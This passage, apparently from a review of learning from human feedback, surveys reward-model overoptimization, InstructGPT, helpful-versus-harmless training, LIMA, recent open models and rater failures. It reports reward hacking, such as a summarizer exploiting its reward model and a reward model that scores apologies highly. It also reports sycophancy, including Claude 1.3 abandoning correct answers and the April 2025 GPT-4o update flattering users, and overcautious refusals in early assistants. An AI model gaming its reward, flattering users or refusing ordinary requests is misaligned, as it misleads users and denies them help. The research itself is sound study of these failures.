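The raters came from a freelancing site and two labelling companies. Before seeing a post, they wrote down what they understood from each summary, which brought out ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

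Raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the reference summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times larger. On a seven-point scale of overall quality, raters gave the top score to 45 percent of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, 20 percent of those from its supervised version, and 23 percent of the reference summaries.

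The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. To control for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. They used this model to calculate preference rates for summaries of equal length. The rates for the feedback-trained models fell by about 5 percentage points, but the larger model's rate was still about 65 percent. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

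The comparison with supervised models is not entirely even, because those models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while collecting the human feedback took thousands of hours of raters' time. Raters could have spent those hours writing excellent summaries for a supervised model to learn from, but the researchers considered this too expensive to test. The experiment therefore shows that human feedback improved on imitating existing summaries, but not that comparing outputs is the best use of raters' time.

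The researchers also took pairs of summaries by the same model and checked how often various measures picked the one a rater preferred. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | 1.3B supervised model | 6.7B supervised model | 6.7B feedback-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| 6.7B reward model | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54% | 57% | 56% |
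| Probability under the 6.7B supervised model | 62% | 54% | 47% |

ROUGE agreed with human raters about 57 percent of the time on the supervised models' summaries, and no more often than chance on those of the feedback-trained model. The metric became less informative as the text improved, as with the restaurant descriptions that Novikova and colleagues studied. The probability of a summary, which likelihood training raises, predicted raters' choices even less well on the best model's summaries, partly because it favours short texts. The reward model's agreement with raters also fell, but only to about the level at which raters agreed with one another.

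A measure that agrees with human judgments on ordinary outputs may not keep doing so when developers optimize for it. To test this, the researchers had the smaller supervised model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-n. With ROUGE as the score, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the three reward models they tried. Earlier work had produced unreadable summaries by training on ROUGE. But best-of-n involves no training, so the details of a reinforcement learning algorithm can't explain this result.

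The reward models were also sensitive to errors in meaning that barely affect a word count. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model gave the original a higher score 97 percent of the time.

However, the larger reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When raters had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 63 percent of the time, whereas other raters preferred it 76 percent of the time. Adding "What should I do?" to a reference summary usually raised the score the smaller model gave it, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where the question is common, so the smaller model had probably learned to associate those words with good summaries.

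### Pushing the score too far

Such flaws do little harm when a reward model only ranks ordinary summaries. They do more harm when it is used in training, because training makes the outputs it overrates more likely.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarizers against an earlier reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and had raters compare the results with the reference summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with raters' choices. For a post about a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge, a summarizer with a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and finished by begging for help. It used nearly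 the same phrases for posts about gymnastics and old scars.

A reward model is also an automatic metric, so developers can overoptimize it as they can ROUGE. They can optimize against it further before quality falls because it is trained on people's choices, but those choices cover only a limited range of outputs.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the failure develops. Having people judge enough outputs at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

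If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient a reflects how quickly outputs improve at first, and b reflects how strongly overoptimization lowers the gold score. The curve for best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Since best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, this means choosing from about 1,400 outputs. Choosing from more would give a higher proxy score but worse outputs. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

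Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model started with better outputs and gained less from training than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to outputs outside the range that the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better in all the comparisons, for example, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Random errors alone do not explain the fall. In the earlier example, keeping the highest-scoring of 100 candidates improved quality despite the errors, and Gao and colleagues show that with independent errors of this kind, the expected gold score keeps rising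 with the proxy score.

A reward model can be imperfect without lowering the quality of a language model's outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates the true reward by the same amount for every output, which still ranks the outputs perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm. Harm comes from errors that favour something a language model can easily produce. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which a language model can add to any answer.

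The KL penalty did not solve the problem in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. It kept the language model closer to its starting point, much as stopping the training early would, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods' results. Correcting for length in the training objective did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

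### How many comparisons are enough

More comparisons allow developers to optimize further, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When K is well below log M, a developer leaves some of the possible improvement unused. When it is well above, the comparisons cannot support the extra optimization, which risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

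The logarithm comes from the limit on how many outputs the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs and, in the theory, contain no information about any others, so a developer can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M outputs is on average at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. That ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons, 4.5 for 10,000 and 4.9 for 100,000.

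This theory treats the quality of each output as independent of the rest, whereas a real reward model can generalize to outputs that nobody compared. But the same pattern appeared when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 percent for the square root of M. Log M alone explained 99.0 percent, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The researchers have not yet tested the pattern with human preferences.

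### What fresh comparisons add

All the comparisons in that experiment were between outputs of one fixed model. In RLHF, the language model changes during training and starts to write outputs that the original raters never saw. A reward model that developers no longer update can only extrapolate to these outputs. New comparisons show directly what raters think of them.

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models in four stages, each time on all the comparisons they had collected. The first stage used 10,790 comparisons. By the last, the data included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from models they had trained against the previous reward model.

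Gao and colleagues calculated how much such repetition should help. If k rounds of training each cover an equal part of the distance d, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score should rise by

b · d · log k

If a and b stay the same from round to round, using four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4·b·d. New comparisons therefore reduce the damage from unfamiliar outputs, which b measures, but not the loss from random errors, which lowers a.

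Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of training with small models and a gold reward model in place of human raters. With a single round, the gold score dropped below zero once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that distance. The best method trained each new reward model on all the labels so far and restarted the language model from its original fine-tuned version. Most of the benefit came within three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. When each round instead continued from the previous round's language model, a model that had overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a new reward model.

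Retraining can also make things worse, because the language model's outputs determine what the next reward model learns from. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show analytically how retraining on outputs that exploit an error can reinforce that error. In their small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. They propose a correction that accounts for how each output would change the next reward model. The best method Wolf and colleagues found probably limits the danger more simply, by keeping the old comparisons and returning the language model to its starting point.

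In most of these experiments, the fresh judgements came from a gold model that researchers could consult as often as they liked, but a developer who wants to satisfy people has no such model. Fresh human judgements provide information about the language model's current outputs that a frozen reward model cannot. They also let the developer check whether a rising reward-model score still means better outputs, which the score alone can't show because it also rises during overoptimization. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends evaluating the finished system with human judgements that developers kept out of its training. This evaluation needs far fewer judgements than training. With 400 independent comparisons, a developer can estimate how often raters prefer one model to another to within about 5 percentage points.

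## What human feedback changed in instruction-following assistants

Unlike a summarizer, an assistant gets many kinds of requests, from writing a poem to explaining code. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback on this wider range of requests. They measured several faults separately, and the results varied a good deal by fault.

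### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they spotted potentially harmful text. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, and over 96 percent were in English. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. They also ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contains between six and 36 pairs, so the reward model had at least 198,000 comparisons to learn from. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

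The written answers, or demonstrations, are not strictly human feedback, because nobody judged a model's output to produce them. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a model trained only on demonstrations, which helps separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the rankings.

### Helpfulness

Raters preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85 percent of the time. Some of that lead comes from GPT-3's failure to treat a prompt as a request, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text, including examples, that would make it behave like an assistant. Raters still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given the best of these introductions. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, with or without the introduction.

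InstructGPT also won 73 percent of comparisons with a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. The rankings therefore improved the model beyond what those demonstrations had achieved, but they took extra time, which the contractors might have spent writing more demonstrations.

The test prompts could have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for its earlier versions, but results were similar on prompts customers had written for GPT-3. A second group of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. But these raters came from the same hiring companies, so their ratings are weak evidence of what people in general would prefer.

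### Accuracy

On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21 versus 41 percent, as mentioned earlier). Results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, show more clearly which stage of training helped. The largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25 percent of the time. Training on demonstrations raised this only to 27 percent, whereas InstructGPT reached 69 percent.

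InstructGPT was also more cautious than GPT-3 when instructed to be. Told to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, it gave true answers to 82 percent of the questions, but only 49 percent were also informative. GPT-3's figures with the same instruction were 57 and 23 percent.

Some of this caution was misplaced. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT began its answer with a warning that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters, who were instructed to reward humility, favoured hedged answers. The model also answered questions as if their false premises were true, giving several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Few of the training prompts contained a false premise, so raters rarely had the chance to reward a correction.

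### Toxicity and bias

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language. The table gives average Perspective scores for the largest models on 5,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, spread evenly from harmless to very toxic.

| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
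|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3, and human ratings of outputs for 1,729 prompts showed the same result. Changing the instruction from respectful to biased raised GPT-3's toxicity score by 0.05 and InstructGPT's by 0.20. Human feedback had made the model better at following instructions, whether polite or abusive. This is consistent with OpenAI having raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

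The model trained only on demonstrations wrote the least toxic text when given no instruction. But raters liked its text least and found that it followed least well from the prompt, so the model may simply have written very short or broken continuations.

Human feedback produced no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Both use pairs of sentences that can expose a stereotype. An unbiased model should give the two sentences equal probability, for an entropy of 1 bit, while a model that is certain of one sentence scores 0. On CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3 and InstructGPT both scored 0.41. When InstructGPT was told to be respectful, its score fell to 0.24, which counts as more bias. But entropy also falls when a model favours the less stereotyped sentence, so the lower score may only mean that InstructGPT had become more certain of its choices.

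### Why public datasets were a poor substitute

By 2022, researchers had assembled large collections of public language tasks and added instructions to them. Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3 on one such collection, FLAN, and another on a second, T0, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time.

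The rankings can't explain all of this, because the model trained only on demonstrations also beat FLAN and T0. Raters preferred it about 70 percent of the time over FLAN and 73 percent over T0. Training on thirteen thousand answers to realistic prompts worked better than training on a million public examples, at least on the kinds of prompts that OpenAI's customers wrote.

Ouyang and colleagues point out that the tasks in public datasets differ from those customers gave the models. The datasets mostly contain problems that automatic metrics can score easily, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18 percent of customer use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. The weakness of metrics on open-ended text had therefore affected which tasks researchers collected for training as well as how they scored models.

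### The cost on standard tests

Training the model to respond to customers' prompts made it worse at some other tasks, a decline that researchers call an alignment tax. The table shows results for the largest models, tested without worked examples. The last column shows InstructGPT.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Feedback, without pretraining text | Feedback, with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
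| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need arithmetic or counting) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The remedy was to keep training on some of the original pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The model then maximized

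average R(x, y) + γ · average log π(text)

where R is the reward after the KL penalty, and the second average covers passages of pretraining text. The coefficient γ, set to 27.8, determines how much predicting that text counts. This recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and took HellaSwag above GPT-3. It did little for DROP in this setting, where most of the loss had come from the demonstrations. With worked examples in the prompt, DROP fell from 35.3 to 27.8 after feedback and recovered to 33.3 with pretraining text.

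A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even 100 times the usual penalty failed to restore the scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely require.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A model that always helps will also help someone who wants to do harm, a conflict OpenAI had left mostly unaddressed. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied this conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their raters chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while in others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful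 one. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

A reward model trained on only one of these sets did much worse than chance on the other, so it had learned something close to the opposite of the second goal. This makes sense for a request such as planning a bank robbery, where the more useful reply is also the more harmful one.

Training on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons worked, particularly for large models, perhaps because they are better at telling a harmful request from an ordinary one. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness dropped by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion.

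Even so, many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing is an easy way to score well on harmlessness, and the training comparisons didn't show the assistant a better way to respond. The problem lay less in using comparisons than in what raters were asked to pick. They chose the more harmful reply at each turn, so the conversations got steadily worse and rarely contained a skilful answer to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and they advised others to have raters pick the best reply instead.

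Other skills held up better in Bai and colleagues' models than in OpenAI's. Small models got worse at standard tests, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given no worked examples and held steady when given some. The team mixed no pretraining text into this training. They expect large models to forget less during fine-tuning. Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 lost skills despite being larger, at 175 billion parameters. The two teams also used mostly different tests.

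Bai and colleagues also tested whether fresh comparisons help, using real raters instead of a gold reward model. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons between outputs of the original model. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, split equally among outputs of the original model, outputs that an early reward model had selected, and outputs of feedback-trained models that the team updated roughly every week. Raters clearly preferred the second assistant.

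### How far a thousand examples go

These projects used tens of thousands of human judgements or more. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that training a good assistant takes far less data. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" was that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and later training only teaches it which format to use with people, so a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference comparisons and no reinforcement learning.

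Raters then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65 percent of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 43 percent with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset that researchers built largely automatically.

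The percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so raters strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57 percent of the time. DaVinci003 also started from a different base model, so its loss is weak evidence against RLHF. A fair test would have added preference training to LIMA itself. The results support the hypothesis better on general competence than on safety. LIMA met the requirements of 44 of the 50 prompts the researchers checked by hand, but it responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. Its training set included only 13 examples of how to handle such requests.

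Lin and colleagues went further, using only their three example answers and an instruction, without changing the network. They got this result with strong base models from 2023. Prompting had helped GPT-3 much less, and it still lost to InstructGPT 71 percent of the time. How much feedback a developer needs therefore depends partly on what the base model has already learned.

Neither method removes people from the process. The 1,000 examples in LIMA came from several sources:

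- 400 were popular questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with the top answer to each. Users had to have given that answer a score of at least 10.
- 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow, which has heavy moderation.
- 150 were stories and poems that the researchers picked by hand from highly rated Reddit posts.
- 200 were prompts and answers that the researchers wrote themselves, in a uniform tone.
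- 50 were tasks from a public collection, lightly edited.

So thousands of people had probably helped judge this material before any training began. Zhou and colleagues also chose the final version of the model by reading its outputs, because perplexity did not track quality. To test how much the selection of data mattered, they trained a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, with and without their filters for quality and style. ChatGPT graded the outputs from 1 to 6, and filtering raised the average grade by half a point.

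Only that final choice of network used human feedback on a model's outputs. *LIMA* is good evidence that developers don't always need many comparisons to get a competent assistant. But it replaces them with fewer, careful human choices, which still require someone to know what a good answer looks like.

### What preference training adds in recent open models

Some developers of open models publish scores after each stage of training, which allows a more direct test of what preference training adds. The Allen Institute for AI has published two detailed sets, one in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and one in *Olmo 3*, which starts from the institute's own. In both, the model first learns to imitate good answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers through DPO, and finally goes through reinforcement learning. The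 last stage mostly rewards answers that pass an automatic check, though Olmo 3 also uses an AI judge for general conversation.

| Test | Tülu 3 70B: imitation | + preferences | + reinforcement learning | Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct: imitation | + preferences | + reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
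| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The preference stage improved chat the most. Both models gained more than 20 points on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a language model prefers their answers to a competitor's, with a correction for length. Tülu's score on TruthfulQA also rose from 55.7 to 67.9. These gains came after imitation training on 939,344 prompts, over 900 times as many as in *LIMA*, so comparisons still helped even with a large supply of good answers to imitate.

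The stage barely improved the models' ability to follow exact instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, and both models became less safe. The decline in safety resembles the conflict that Bai and colleagues found, but neither report isolates the cause, and the version of Olmo trained to reason at length did not become less safe. Math scores usually improved, but the score of the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 fell from 63.4 to 59.9 before reinforcement learning raised it to 67.3.

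Olmo's developers also found a case where comparisons helped and imitation did not. Further training on worked solutions by Qwen3 32B, a strong model, made the reasoning version of Olmo worse. They then paired such solutions with much poorer ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, and trained Olmo to prefer the better of each pair. This improved its results on many tests and, on competition mathematics, raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts would be correct. The latter increase suggests that preference training did more than change the model's style or make it more consistent at problems it could already solve.

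Later training can undo some of the gain. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, preference training raised the chat score from 69.1 to 78.6. The score then fell to 74.2 after reinforcement learning and, after a longer run, to 69.1, where it had started. Over that longer run, the score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5 to 78.1. Not all developers train in this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the preference stage after reinforcement learning for Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model.

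However, these figures measure the effect of preference training, and most of the preferences did not come from people. For Tülu 3, an AI judge compared most of the answers. For Olmo's main set of pairs, the developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without comparing the two. They added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter version, the first kind of pair raised the average score from 51.9 to 57.6, the second kind to 57.4, and both together to 60.4. The test included no new comparisons by human raters, so it can't show whether those would have worked better or worse.

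People still made some of the decisions. Both sources of pairs favoured long answers, and a model trained on them became wordy. Olmo's developers limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the conversational data, which lowered scores on several benchmarks, particularly in mathematics. They kept the limit despite the lower scores because, when they tried the models themselves, they almost always preferred the shorter and more direct one. They also used such informal trials to choose the final version. These trials were a form of human feedback, on a much smaller scale than at OpenAI in 2022.

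Preference training without human raters also has side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B showed sycophancy by agreeing with users to tell them what they wanted to hear. The rate more than doubled after the preference stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. It rose less when preference training used only the developers' GPT-judged pairs than when it used only the pairs from the large and small Qwen models. No human rater had chosen between the answers in either set, so raters' taste for flattery can't have been the direct cause.

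## Where human judgement misleads training

Human feedback can also cause the faults it is meant to fix. A rater who overlooks a false statement may well choose the answer that contains it. If a writing style makes errors harder to notice, training will reward that style too.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers judge 900 texts, mostly summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and another checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Getting facts wrong or misreporting the prompt lowered it much less, so the quality raters either missed many of these errors or didn't mind them.

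Raters also struggled to judge factual accuracy separately from other qualities. Hosking and colleagues included some answers to different prompts. These deserved low marks for relevance, but raters also marked them as less factual, even though an off-topic statement can be true.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

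| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found fewer. The crowdworkers found errors about a tenth as often as the researchers did in assertive answers, and more than half as often in cautious ones. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

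The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles, so each percentage is based on at most 60 answers. They also knew what they were testing. The difference between 12.5 and 24.6 percent could be due to chance, but the difference between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is unlikely to be.

Confident wording also correlated with higher quality scores (0.68). Llama 2 13B Chat, the only model in the experiment trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than the others at the same quality. It also had a different base model and data, so Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary evidence.

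People usually propose hiring better raters or asking raters about errors directly. The researchers' own checks support hiring better raters, since the researchers found errors in ordinary answers almost five times as often as the crowdworkers did. The checks don't show whether this was because the researchers had more knowledge, motivation or time.

Direct questions helped in one respect, because raters who had filled in the error checklist gave quality scores that followed the errors more closely than other raters' scores did. But a checklist can only draw attention to errors that a rater is able to find, and the crowdworkers in the table were already answering a direct question about facts. The way developers combine answers can also hide errors. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict of four raters, and the second used a similar procedure, so an error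 that only one of the four noticed would not have appeared in the result.

Raters can check for errors more easily when the prompt includes the source text, because they can compare the answer with it without looking anything up. InstructGPT made up less information than GPT-3 on tasks of this kind.

### Agreement with the user

Raters can also reward agreement even when they know the facts, which leads to sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

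"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences reward agreeing with the user, using 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from those features. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

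Sharma and colleagues then wrote answers to 266 popular misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. The bare correction was a weak alternative because it explained nothing. The reward model usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, though for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The reward model had learned partly from AI feedback, so its scores are not a direct measure of human judgement. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

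Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both the user's claim and how far each answer endorsed it. They did this for three sets of human comparisons: those of Bai and colleagues; votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

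| Comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak overall but often strong where agreement was right. Among correct factual claims in the data from Bai and colleagues, for instance, the more agreeable answer led by 14.5 points. The three datasets differed sharply on moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, where the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that raters generally like flattery.

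Even a weak preference can have a large effect once developers optimize for it. In the comparisons from Bai and colleagues, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.35. Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to give two answers that differ only in this respect. If it is trained to the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, it becomes e^(0.35/0.1), or about 33, times more likely to give the agreeable answer than the other. This assumes that the reward model rewards agreement itself by the full 0.35, which might happen if the users in its training data were mostly right and the data included few examples where agreement was a mistake.

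Changing who rates the answers, and how, may help. Community Alignment's results are encouraging, but its prompts and answers also differ from those of the other sets, so its raters may not explain the results. Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler change. Before each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored, they inserted an exchange in which a user asks for truthful answers. Choosing answers by these scores led to less sycophancy, so the reward model could distinguish truthful answers better than it did in ordinary scoring.

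Human raters do not cause all sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after preference training without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

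Training can go wrong when the raters are the users themselves, as it did at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings probably added to the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI gave no measurement of how much each change contributed.

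Human judgement failed a second time when OpenAI tested the update before release. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and it did well on automated tests, though none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that those ratings encouraged.

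People may not see flattery as a fault in the answers they receive. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Unlike hired raters, who judge answers to other people's questions, users rate replies about their own plans and opinions, usually before they know whether the advice was good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

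OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the metrics look good. The ratings it wrongly trusted and the doubts it wrongly overruled were both human feedback, but the doubts came from testers who knew the company's written rules for the model's behaviour and had spent considerable time with the model.

### Persuasive wrong answers

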